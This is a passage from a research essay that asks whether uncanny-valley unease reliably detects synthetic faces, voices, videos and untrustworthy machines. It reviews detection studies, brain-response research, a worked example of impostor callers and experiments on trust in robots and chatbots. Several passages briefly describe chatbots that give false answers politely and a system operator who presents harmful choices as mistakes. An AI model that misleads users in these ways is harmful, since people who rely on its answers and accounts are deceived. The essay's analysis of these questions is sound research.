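None of these explanations covers a machine without a face or body. In 2012, the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed that people are unnerved by machines that seem to have conscious experiences and by humans who seem to lack them. According to Diel and colleagues, the study materials included videos of an android, a written description of a supercomputer and a photograph of a man. The supercomputer matters most here because a written description has no skin or eyes that could look wrong. Another team replicated the findings in 2020.

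This is the best experimental support for the uncanny valley of mind. It may also help explain some reactions to bodies, since other research has found that people start to perceive a mind in a face when it looks nearly human, and that the eyes matter especially. But it cannot explain all of these reactions, because a badly proportioned face can disturb people without seeming to feel anything.

On this account, people feel uneasy when something they thought could not feel appears to do so. That would make their unease relevant to moral status in a way that a reaction to odd proportions is not. But they are still responding to the appearance of feeling. A written description can trigger the unease, so a chatbot that merely claimed to be sad might also trigger it.

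Stein and MacDorman attribute the unease to a threat to human uniqueness. Their explanation differs from Gray and Wegner's because a machine that wrote good poems could pose that threat without seeming to feel anything. Siebert and colleagues allow for a similar fear, of technology taking over, and suspect that science fiction encourages it. They suggest that "uncanny valley" may be a name for several different reactions. The monkey studies support this, since a threat to human uniqueness could explain unease about a chatbot but not why a macaque looks away from a furless face.

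If the unease comes from concern about human uniqueness, it is about the person who feels it. Someone may have good reason to worry about what a capable machine means for their work or sense of self, but that worry is not evidence of whether the machine is honest or reliable. Perfecting the machine could also increase this worry while removing the unease caused by its flaws.

### Chatbots and voices

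Most people seem comfortable talking to a chatbot. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people discussed stress, a nightmare or a problem at work with a chatbot whose personality they could adjust using eight sliders. Many treated it as a partner, and some compared it to a therapist or a trusted friend. The researchers had considered the uncanny valley a risk, but report that it "did not emerge prominently". One participant called the chatbot a good buddy while remaining "always aware that I'm talking to a machine".

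The study is a weak test because participants could turn down any trait they disliked, nearly all of them had used chatbots before, and the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is now well behind the best ones. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an apparent mind reliably disturbs people, since participants praised this chatbot as attentive and compassionate.

The effect may be different for voices. Diel and colleagues found an effect in experiments that distorted human voices, so a sound can be uncanny without a face. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the effect is weaker for voice assistants than for bodies, but also newer work suggesting that it returns when a voice sounds more natural than the conversation does. Sesame's generated speech had that imbalance, but its listeners only chose between clips, and preferring one clip does not show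 that the other was eerie.

Software can also unsettle people by what it does. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) studied 48 people who wrote with an AI editor. One version made suggestions only when the writer asked. A second made them unprompted while the writer was typing. The third also made unprompted suggestions, but it had its own cursor, which wandered through the text, fidgeted and typed each correction letter by letter.

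In interviews, some people found the humanlike behaviour creepy and felt that somebody was watching or judging them. One said it was "a bit eerie, like someone else is reading my text". Another feared that a more humanlike tool might replace people, which fits the uniqueness explanation. But others liked the company or soon stopped noticing the cursor. One compared the experience to writing in front of a stranger, which suggests ordinary discomfort at being watched that a human editor could cause just as well.

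The three versions averaged 76.3, 64.7 and 77.4 on a scale that measures how good a conversational partner the software seems. The middle version scored lowest, but participants also rated it the least humanlike of the three, so on a graph like Mori's it would be at the left-hand end, not in a valley between the other two.

The cursor's effect also suggests that this kind of unease responds to visible signs of being read. One participant pointed out that the second version read the writer's text as it appeared, just as the third did. The cursor only made this reading visible, so a designer who removed it would make writers feel less watched without giving them more privacy.

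## Whether the feeling detects fakes and threats

Unease can detect fakes or threats only if it is more common when they are present than when they are absent. To test this, researchers can compare the hit rate, which is the share of fakes or threats that cause unease, with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that do. If 60% of fakes and 60% of real people cause unease, the feeling doesn't help tell them apart.

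Hardly any studies have measured both rates for unease itself. Many more have asked people to say which faces, voices or videos are fake. Anyone who feels more uneasy about fakes than about real ones should be able to use that feeling to answer, so these studies give a rough idea of how well unease could detect fakes.

### Telling synthetic people from real ones

In most of these tests about half the items are fake, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%. The best-known early result is from Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid in 2022. Scientific American reported that their first group of participants classified 48.2% of faces correctly, and that a second group, which received feedback, classified about 59% correctly. A third group of 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked from 1 to 7, giving the synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Nightingale said the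 researchers had expected the synthetic faces to be rated less trustworthy, which is also what we would expect if these faces were still in Mori's valley.

Deepfakes are synthetic images, recordings or videos that realistically imitate people. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an average detection accuracy of 55.5%. People did best with audio, at 62%, but the confidence interval ran from 38% to 83%, which is why the preprint, *As good as chance*, describes performance as at chance level.

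Newer results for faces vary much more. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people judged photographs and portraits made with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and were right 85.2% of the time. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026), 172 young adults saw each face for 2.75 seconds and were right 65.5% of the time. The 165 people who took an online test for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) averaged 54%. The 25 students in Milan tested for *Neural signatures of hyper-realistic AI-generated faces* (Proverbio and Dosaikina, 2026) did worst. They recognised only 33% of the AI faces as artificial and called 38% of the real faces artificial, so they were slightly more likely to suspect a real face than a fake one.

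The choice of pictures probably explains much of this spread, since Pavão deliberately picked difficult cases. The type of generator matters too, and newer ones are not always more convincing. The faces that fooled the Milan students came from StyleGAN2, an older system whose faces tend to be close to the average of the photographs it learned from. Miller, Steward and colleagues found in *AI Hyperrealism* that people judged White AI faces of this kind to be human more often than real White faces, and that those who made the most errors were the most confident. Ivory's team used Adobe Firefly, a newer type of generator, and found no such effect. Their participants thought the synthetic faces stood out slightly more than the real ones.

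A swindler can also pick the best of many attempts, so people's low scores on carefully chosen pictures may better indicate how well they would spot fraud.

The largest study of voices is an online game that Müller and Choong (2026) describe in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*. Its 1,768 players heard one clip at a time and decided whether each was real. On average, half the clips were fake, and the fakes came from 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes, close to the 72.9% caught in a similar game in 2021. But they correctly identified only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech, though the two games used different clips, which may account for some of the change.

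Fakes were also easier to detect in the game than they would be on a telephone call. Players knew that any clip might be fake, could replay it as often as they liked and learned the answer after every round. Ivory's participants heard each voice once, without feedback, and were right only 54% of the time about clones made with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Their confidence weakly predicted their accuracy with faces but did not predict it with voices.

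An impostor imitating a relative has to sound like that particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was an AI clone of the voice in the other, the median listener judged 83.3% of the pairs to be the same person. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the figure was 11.1%.

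Results for video are similar. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 Americans silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people averaged 60%. The 80 people in *FakeParts* (2025) did better, at 75.3%, but they found subtle changes, such as a filled-in part of the picture, harder to spot than an obvious change of style.

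Accuracy also depends on what people look for. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), viewers who relied on appearance, such as irregularities in a face, correctly judged 84% of deepfakes. Those who relied on production quality correctly judged 48% and tended to be overconfident. This is good evidence for looking carefully at faces, but weaker evidence for trusting a general sense that something is off.

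Text conversations give people the fewest cues for telling a machine from a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), an interrogator typed to a person and a program at the same time and then chose which was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, interrogators chose it 73% of the time, so they were right less often than if they had guessed at random. In an earlier and easier version of the test, people talked to one partner at a time and judged GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations.

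### Whether fakes feel eerier

In a pilot study by Xue and colleagues, 100 people each watched 12 clips, guessed which were AI-generated and rated their eeriness on nine seven-point scales, such as creepy to not creepy and weird to normal. Among the 42 clips the researchers later used, the AI clips averaged 3.26 for eeriness and the real ones 3.07. The difference was not statistically significant, even though two of the scales, artificial to natural and synthetic to real, measured fakeness almost directly.

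A clip's subject seems to have affected how eerie it felt more than whether it was real or AI-generated. Clips about the environment averaged 3.39 for eeriness, and entertainment clips averaged 2.94. Real environmental footage felt eerier (3.36) than AI-generated entertainment (3.02), so a viewer who judged by eeriness would have suspected the real footage.

The researchers tested only good fakes, because they had already excluded videos that looked artificial overall. With about 20 ratings per clip, they could also have missed a small difference. But this is the most direct evidence available on whether eeriness distinguishes current fakes from real footage, and the researchers found no sign that it does.

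Viewers who don't know they are in a detection test are closer to the everyday situation. In a study described in PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings*, some people watched genuine clips of the actor Tom Cruise and others watched a set that included a deepfake of him. Among people who weren't warned, 33% of those who saw the deepfake noticed something unusual, compared with 34% of those who saw only real clips. In a group that had been warned, 78.4% still failed to pick out the fake.

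People can also suspect fakes when none are present. Dolan (2025), in *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, reports an experiment that used only photographs of real people. Most participants confidently called many of the photographs fake, and subjective impressions strongly influenced their judgments.

A literature review in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) concludes from Nightingale and Farid's results that "a viewer's sense of unease is not a usable cue". That is reasonable for those faces, but trust is an indirect measure of unease, since a figure can seem both warm and uncanny.

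These findings are consistent with the experiments in which clumsy near-human figures made people uneasy. Even in Nightingale and Farid's study, some of the fakes fooled very few participants. The feeling probably does detect bad fakes, so its hit rate depends on what share of the fakes people encounter are bad.

### Responses in the brain

The brain may register fakes that people fail to report. In *Are you for real?*, researchers could tell from viewers' brain activity whether they were looking at a real or an AI-generated face, although the viewers reported seeing no difference. Casey Becker, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, described how deepfakes of moving faces produced a response associated with violated expectations, even though viewers could not consciously detect them. *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity* reports that brain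 activity differed between cloned and natural voices in 25 listeners, whom the clones partly fooled.

The researchers' analysis of the brain recordings separated the real pictures from the fake ones, but the viewers neither got a feeling about which were fake nor answered correctly, so they had no warning to act on. A defender of the warning view might still hope that the old alarm is working below awareness, but some difference in brain activity is to be expected whenever two sets of pictures differ, whether or not the difference means anything to the viewer.

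Proverbio and Dosaikina recorded people's brain activity as they viewed 440 faces, looking for ones with a bluish tint. Nobody had told them that half the faces were artificial. Several brain responses were stronger for the AI faces. In University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces* (2026), Proverbio says the rejection typical of the uncanny valley "has shifted to a deeper, neural and unconscious level".

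Her own paper offers a less alarming interpretation, in which the stronger responses are signs of familiarity and aesthetic appeal. Other students had rated the AI faces as more attractive than the real ones (3.12 against 2.31 out of 5). If this interpretation is right, the brain responds differently to these fakes, but the difference makes people like them more.

Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning signal more directly in *When fakes feel real*. They scanned the brains of younger and older adults who were rating how real various genuine and fake faces looked, and focused on the anterior insula, a region that earlier studies had linked to noticing untrustworthy faces. This region was less active for fake faces than for genuine ones, although a warning signal should have made it more active. It was also less active for any face that the participant considered more real.

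On average, both age groups also rated the fake faces as more likely to be real than the real ones. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to 5 (certainly real), adults aged 60 and over gave the fakes an average of 1.28 and the real faces 0.17. Younger adults gave the fakes 0.43 and the real faces 0.18. The researchers had removed pictures with obvious flaws.

Washburn and colleagues describe the insula's response as a muted warning. That may be too specific, since the insula is involved in many other things and participants were judging how real the faces looked at the time. Washburn and colleagues also write that current AI images do not create uncanny feelings, but they asked participants only about realness. Still, their results are evidence against a hidden alarm in the place where one seemed most likely.

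### Why a fake need not be a threat

Someone who could recognise every synthetic voice would still not know which callers were honest. A hospital's automated appointment reminder might sound eerie but be accurate. A swindler might use a cloned voice that sounds pleasant, and many swindlers use their own voices.

People are not much better at detecting dishonesty in each other. In 2006, the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which people judged, without special equipment or training, whether someone was lying. Average accuracy was 54%. People recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

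Machines are likely to be harder to judge than people. A person who lies may be visibly nervous, but a speech generator can read true and false sentences in the same tone, which its maker or user chooses. Honest and dishonest companies can also buy the same voice from the same supplier.

The warning view can still hold even if unease is an unreliable lie detector. Ivory and colleagues describe truth-default theory, which says that people assume what they see and hear is genuine until something makes them suspicious. Their participants leaned towards answering "real" for both faces and voices, although they knew that some were synthetic. The researchers expect this bias to be stronger in everyday life, where nobody has told people to look for fakes. Unease might interrupt this assumption, and it would not have to be right very often to be useful, as long as fraud is likely enough when people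 feel uneasy to justify a check.

### A caller who might be an impostor

An example with invented numbers makes it possible to say how likely is likely enough. Suppose one caller in 100 is an impostor, and that listeners feel uneasy with 60% of impostors and 20% of honest callers. Later, better voice software cuts the 60% to 22% and changes nothing else. Out of 10,000 calls, 100 come from impostors and 9,900 from honest callers:

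| | Impostors | Honest callers | Chance that the caller is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener uneasy, older fakes | 60 | 1,980 | 60 ÷ 2,040 = 2.9% |
| Listener calm, older fakes | 40 | 7,920 | 40 ÷ 7,960 = 0.5% |
| Listener uneasy, better fakes | 22 | 1,980 | 22 ÷ 2,002 = 1.1% |
| Listener calm, better fakes | 78 | 7,920 | 78 ÷ 7,998 = 1.0% |

Suppose also that a check, such as ringing back on a known number, takes time and trouble worth 10 and always exposes an impostor, while a successful fraud causes a loss of 500. A check is then worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2%.

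With the older fakes, listeners should check only when they feel uneasy. About 97% of those checks will find an honest caller, but as with Nesse's lion, the false alarms are worth accepting. Over the 10,000 calls, never checking costs 50,000 in fraud, and checking everyone costs 100,000. Checking only when uneasy costs 20,400 for the checks and 20,000 for the 40 frauds that get through, a total of 40,400, which is 9,600 less than never checking.

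With the better fakes, the chance of fraud is below 2% whether the listener is uneasy or calm, so checking is not worthwhile in either case. Listeners who still check when they feel uneasy pay 59,020, which is 9,020 more than if they ignored the feeling. They are unlikely to notice the change, because they feel uneasy almost as often as before, on 2,002 calls instead of 2,040.

With these costs, the feeling is worth acting on only when the hit rate is above about 40%, or roughly twice the false alarm rate. A hit rate of 22% is well below that. The hit rate divided by the false alarm rate determines how much a warning should change anyone's mind. This ratio was 3 with the older fakes and 1.1 with the better ones.

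Real experiments can be compared in the same way. Apart from the Tom Cruise study, the figures below are deliberate verdicts rather than feelings.

| What people judged | Fakes or lies flagged | Real or honest cases flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices in 2021 (Müller and Choong) | 72.9% | 27.3% | 2.7 |
| Firefly faces (Ivory and colleagues) | 57.3% | 26.4% | 2.2 |
| Voices in 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 2.0 |
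| Everyday video clips (Xue and colleagues) | 61.5% | 36.6% | 1.7 |
| Lies (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 1.2 |
| Cloned voices (Ivory and colleagues) | 51.4% | 43.5% | 1.2 |
| Tom Cruise clips, no warning (PsyPost) | 33% | 34% | 1.0 |
| StyleGAN2 faces (Proverbio and Dosaikina) | 33% | 38% | 0.9 |

In the invented example, a suspicion as good as those in the first two rows would justify a check. Suspicion of voices in 2026 has a ratio of 1.98, just short of the 2.02 needed, and the rows below it fall well short. The main exception is the 85.2% accuracy on portraits, which would give a ratio of almost 6 if the errors were split evenly between real and fake faces.

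The result also depends on what is at stake. With the older fakes, the feeling should affect whether listeners check a caller only if a fraud would cost between about 340 and 1,990. Below that range they should never check, and above it they should check every caller, however calm they feel. With the better fakes, the range shrinks to between about 910 and 1,025. Someone asked for a very large sum should check in either case, even if the call seems completely normal. Müller and Choong mention a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

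### How perfecting removes the signal

A company can weaken the warning that unease provides without intending to, because it can have good reasons to improve synthetic speech. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* mentions screen readers for people with impaired vision and speaking devices for people who have lost their voices. But swindlers can use the better voice too, and every improvement that makes it more pleasant for honest users also makes it less likely to cause unease when used for fraud.

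Perfecting machine voices removes some false alarms, because honest machines stop sounding eerie. If most honest callers were machines, this might keep the ratio up. But most of the honest callers people worry about are human, and better software does not change how they sound. It may even make people more suspicious of them, as Müller and Choong believe has happened with real recordings, which would add false alarms. In the example, even if listeners still felt uneasy with 60% of impostors, the feeling would stop being worth acting on once they also felt uneasy with about 30% of honest callers.

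Players in Müller and Choong's game caught about 75% of the voices from an older type of speech system, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services. Anyone can easily use these services, so the voices that people are worst at catching are among those a swindler is most likely to choose. The overall hit rate hides this difference. It looked almost the same as in 2021 partly because many of the 138 systems in the game were of older, more obvious kinds.

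People have trouble learning from experience because they remember the crude fakes they caught and never find out about many of the good ones they missed. Their record therefore looks better to them than it is. In Xue and colleagues' study, the lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% right but got 45%.

Gray, Davis and colleagues found that people with exceptional face recognition skills were better than others at spotting synthetic faces (*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, 2025). Washburn and colleagues cite two studies in which training helped, one of them with lasting results. But training teaches people which flaws to look for, and a developer who wants realistic faces will try to remove the same flaws.

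*Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* compared people's brain responses to human faces with their responses to androids and lifelike masks. One difference appeared about 600 milliseconds after the picture, and the researchers think it may correspond to the sense of unease. They suggest that such signals might be used to train generative AI quickly. Developers could eventually train a generator to produce faces that do not set off this response, removing the unease without learning what caused it.

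## Whether unease leads people to check and comfort leads them to trust

The calculations about impostor callers assumed that a listener who felt uneasy would call back on a known number. If uneasy listeners freeze or pay anyway, their unease does little to protect them, even if it accurately detects impostors. Critics of comfortable design claim that people who feel at ease stop checking. Both claims are about behavior, so ratings of eeriness or liking cannot settle them.

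### How discomfort turns into checking

The clearest description of unease turning into scrutiny comes from research on email. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT experts about fraudulent messages they had caught in their own inboxes. The experts went through three stages:

1. They tried to make sense of the email and noticed small things that were off about it.
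2. Something in the message, usually a link they were supposed to click, reminded them that phishing exists. They became suspicious and looked for technical details that would settle the question.
3. They deleted the email or reported it.

Discomfort alone did not get the experts to the second stage. According to Wash's popular account in the trade magazine IDM, they noticed oddities, such as a colleague emailing about something without first mentioning it in person, and felt uncomfortable, but they investigated only after the reminder.

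People without technical training behave much the same way. In Route Fifty's *How to Identify Phishing Emails and Foil Attacks* (2021), Wash writes that almost everyone he talked to had noticed several problems in a fake email and felt uncomfortable about it. If they thought of phishing, they were good at investigating, usually by contacting the sender or asking someone else. In *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection*, Wash, Nthala and Rader surveyed 297 Americans about a phishing email they had received and also found many similarities with the experts.

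Unease therefore seems to lead people to check only when they also have an idea of what might be wrong. People often get strange emails that turn out to be real, so they are used to explaining strangeness away. Someone who finds a caller's voice slightly off may blame a bad line or a cold unless they have heard of voice cloning. If so, publicity about voice cloning could make weak unease more useful without making it more accurate.

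Wash asked the experts only about emails they had caught, so the interviews cannot show how often they felt discomfort but caught nothing. The discomfort came from a message's content and how it fitted into the reader's life, and nobody in these studies was reacting to a near-human face or voice.

### Advice from an eerie doctor

When the unease does come from a face, it seems to change people's behaviour very little. In *Creepy, but Persuasive* (2021), 441 students each played a patient in an online consultation about possible diabetes. The doctor was a filmed actor, a cartoon or one of three computer-animated figures, one with eyes enlarged by 50%. He also had either a good or a poor bedside manner.

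Participants found the three animated figures eerier than the actor and the cartoon. But the doctor's appearance had no significant effect on whether they intended to follow his advice, or on changes in diet and exercise, which 329 of them reported in a second survey at least a week later. A good bedside manner increased their intention to follow the advice and their physical activity.

The eeriness may still have affected what people thought about. The cold, eerie doctor prompted what psychologists call heuristic processing, in which people judge a message by features of whoever delivers it. The warm doctor prompted systematic processing, in which they evaluate the message itself. This result suggests that an eerie face could encourage people to scrutinize the speaker at the expense of checking whether what he says is right. However, the eerie doctor was also cold, and his rudeness may have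 been the main distraction.

Other studies of virtual doctors also found that eeriness mattered little. In *The doctor's digital double*, an earlier role-playing study, a realistic animated doctor effectively replaced the human actor in persuading people to follow medical advice, and participants enjoyed the animated consultation more. In *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, people who found a virtual doctor eerier tended to rate it slightly less competent (r = −0.19), but this weak link could be due to chance.

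In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori showed 338 women a message recommending either mammography or psychotherapy. Some saw a human professional, and others saw a lifelike avatar labelled as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 out of 7 against 5.73) but were just as likely to say they would act on the message (4.82 against 4.72). Sartore and Signori also report that the avatar was eerier, but their table gives it the lower eeriness score (4.38 against 5.25), so that result is hard to interpret.

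These findings suggest that patients do not reject good advice just because it comes from a virtual doctor with an odd-looking face. That should reassure anyone who wants to use virtual doctors, and it weakens the argument that designers must remove eeriness before such systems can help people. It also weakens the view that unease works as a warning, because if an eerie face does not stop people from following good advice, it probably does not stop them from following bad advice either. None of the experiments tested this directly, since the doctors gave sensible advice and patients had no errors to catch.

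### A robot that starts to misbehave

Bad behaviour has a much clearer effect than an odd appearance. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, studied how people's trust in a robot changed when it began to make mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. For half of them, Pepper was expressive: it made eye contact, gestured, nodded and made brief sounds of agreement. For the others, it spoke the same words but stayed motionless.

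Each man had three sessions with the robot. A session began with four minutes of small talk about a subject such as travel or superpowers, followed by two tasks:

- The participant imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. Pepper then argued for one of the other two.
- The participant ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's criticism and could change the ranking.

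Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons for its choices, and asked participants to repeat themselves. The researchers counted how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also gave participants questionnaires about trust, measured activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor, and measured the hormone oxytocin in saliva samples.

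Once the errors began, Pepper's influence on decisions fell by more than half, and participants' own ratings of trust fell sharply for both versions of the robot. Pepper looked the same in all three sessions, so its behavior, not its appearance, made the men suspicious. Their suspicion was reasonable, since its arguments had become worse. Ewart de Visser, one of the researchers, says in George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* that trust in robots needs to be "calibrated rather than simply maximized".

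It is less clear whether errors reduced trust more when the robot was expressive. George Mason University reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and more dramatically, and according to the paper's abstract, expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, write that errors reduced both trust and influence, whether or not Pepper was expressive. They report that expressiveness changed how participants' brains processed the errors.

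When the expressive Pepper misbehaved, activity rose in two brain regions that people use to notice broken expectations and work out what others intend. Participants whose two regions worked together more closely had more oxytocin, and those with more oxytocin trusted the robot less and followed its advice less often. These links did not appear with the motionless robot. The researchers think the oxytocin reflected vigilance towards a partner that was breaking social rules, although the hormone is best known for its role in bonding.

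The part of the study that most resembles a bodily warning system is also the least certain. The researchers call the analysis behind the chain exploratory, and it depends on differences between about 25 people, all young men. The errors always came in the third session, so tiredness or boredom could have caused some of the change. Additional analyses that varied the order gave only slight support for the pattern.

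Stress is another possible explanation for the hormone result. *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels* cites several studies in which stress raised oxytocin. In its own experiment, oxytocin fell in people who spent time with PARO, a robot designed to be touched, possibly because the robot relaxed them. A man whom a robot keeps interrupting may be stressed, which could raise his oxytocin.

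The fall in Pepper's influence doesn't depend on any of this, but participants only gave the robot's suggestions less weight, which is not quite the same as scrutinizing them. They had no means of checking the suggestions, and for the paintings there was nothing to check, because the task asked for their own preferences.

### Discomfort that keeps people talking

Other experiments suggest that people who are uncomfortable with a robot's conduct may challenge it instead of withdrawing. In *Examining the Impact of Robot Norm Violations on Participants’ Trust, Discomfort, Behaviour* (Lawrence, Azizi and colleagues, 2025), 62 people took turns with a mobile robot in a competitive scavenger hunt, and the robot broke social norms with some of them. *The impact of social norm violations on participants perception*, which covers the same kind of hunt, gives cheating and loud noises as examples of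 these violations.

People who met the rude robot felt more discomfort and showed more physical signs of stress than those whose robot behaved properly. They trusted it less, enjoyed the game less and thought the robot was less competent. They also talked more during the game.

People's responses seem to depend on the type of misconduct. In Scassellati's *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, 80 people played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors with a robot that cheated, cursed, insulted them or, in the control group, stretched its hand. People reacted strongly to all three kinds of bad behaviour, but only cheating led them to speak more to the robot. This may be because cheating gave them a reason to dispute the score, while an insult could upset them without giving them one.

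Objecting to a robot's cheating is closer to scrutiny than looking away from an eerie face is. But these experiments cannot show how often discomfort leads to avoidance, because the participants had agreed to play a game and had little reason to walk out, whereas someone who feels the same discomfort with a robot in a shop can leave.

All of these robots also visibly broke social rules. A chatbot that gives a false answer politely and fluently breaks no social rule that its user can see. An engineer in Díaz and colleagues' focus groups got the damaging command from a chatbot through an error of this kind. Discomfort with a machine's conduct can protect people from one that rambles and interrupts, but still leave them exposed to one that is polite and wrong.

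People may also forgive a machine that explains itself. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, participants followed either a virtual human or a robot that led them into a hazard. If the partner explained that it had failed to detect the threat, participants again thought it able, well-meaning and honest. If it said that it had knowingly chosen a faster but riskier route, only their view of its ability recovered. Whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot made no difference. The operator of a dishonest system therefore has a reason to present every harmful choice as a mistake, and people might accept the excuse just as readily from a machine that looks eerie or mechanical.

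### When anxiety makes people lean on advice

Unease could also make people less independent. Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer (2012), in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern*, reported eight experiments in which anxious people were more likely than calm people to ask for advice and to follow it. The researchers proposed that anxiety lowered people's confidence in their own judgement. Anxious people also failed to tell good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one.

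If unease about a machine worked in the same way, an AI assistant that made people anxious might also make them trust their own judgement less and rely on the assistant more. But the pattern did not extend to other negative emotions, and eeriness is not the same as anxiety. Anxiety about their health may well lead someone to want an adviser, but they may want a different one if they find that adviser creepy.

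There is also serious reason to be cautious about the anxiety paper's data. Many Co-Authors, a project by six of Francesca Gino's collaborators, including Schweitzer, reports that in 2023 Harvard University asked journals to retract four of her papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Both of her co-authors on the anxiety paper told Many Co-Authors that she had been involved in collecting the data for five of its eight experiments. They did not know whether she had been involved in the other three, and neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. This does not show that the findings are false, but it is a reason not to rely on them much without independent replication.

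A separate study, *Influence of anxiety and the degree of benevolence on advice-taking*, gives some support to the first finding. People who felt anxious at the time were more receptive to advice than people in a neutral state, while people with generally anxious personalities were not. The study doesn't establish that passing anxiety makes people worse at recognising bad advice.

An earlier paper, for which Gino was also the lead author, is useful mainly for its method. Gino and Schweitzer (2008), in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love*, asked 109 students to guess people's weights from photographs, then showed them another person's supposed guesses and let them revise their own. They measured the weight of advice:

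weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and changes their answer to 160 has a score of 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A score of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

Before the second round, the students watched a film clip chosen to make them angry, grateful or neither. The paper reports that grateful students gave the advice more weight than neutral students did, and angry students gave it less. Grateful students also ended up more accurate. The advice was always within 10 pounds of the truth, so following it helped. Gino and Schweitzer point out that people who start with good estimates and receive bad advice would be worse off if they became more receptive.

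People should be less influenced by Pepper only when the robot's advice is bad, so an experiment needs to include both good and bad advice to tell whether people have become more discerning or just more stubborn.

### Friendlier chatbots and trust

The claim that comfort lowers people's guard has had one large test. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of 3,500 people in ten countries, all of whom chatted in their own language with OpenAI's GPT-4o and knew it was an AI. The first surveyed 1,100 people across all ten countries. The second was an experiment that changed the chatbot's design, with another 2,400 people in six of those countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States.

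In the survey, people had a short conversation with a chatbot about everyday matters such as food. Afterwards, about 68% rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked in an open question what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of people mentioned consciousness. More people mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). About 76% said they would prefer a more humanlike chatbot.

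The researchers used these answers to design the experiment, which varied two things:

- **Design characteristics.** The humanlike version had a name, such as Alex, and a human emoji. It wrote informally and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, consistent style.
- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's personality. The other version was factual and kept to the task.

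Two versions of each made four chatbots. People rated the chatbot that was humanlike in both respects 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the one that was machine-like in both. They also sent it modestly more messages, by a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). Some of that increase may have occurred because the humanlike version wrote more and people responded by writing more themselves.

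The researchers measured trust with a trust game, in which players decide how much to hand over to a partner in the hope of getting more back. Participants could entrust up to 100 points to the chatbot, and the outcome affected their reward. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002).

A result like this could mean that the experiment was too small to find a difference, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. It ruled out an effect large enough to matter, which they defined as a fifth of a standard deviation. The likely explanation is that the humanlike chatbot did not seem more competent or intelligent, and people had no other reason to trust it with more points.

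The average may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more likely to say they trusted the chatbot, would use it again and saw it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and informal style but little warmth had the opposite effects. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest the Japanese participants may have experienced something like the uncanny valley, but they did not measure eeriness. They describe these comparisons as exploratory because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

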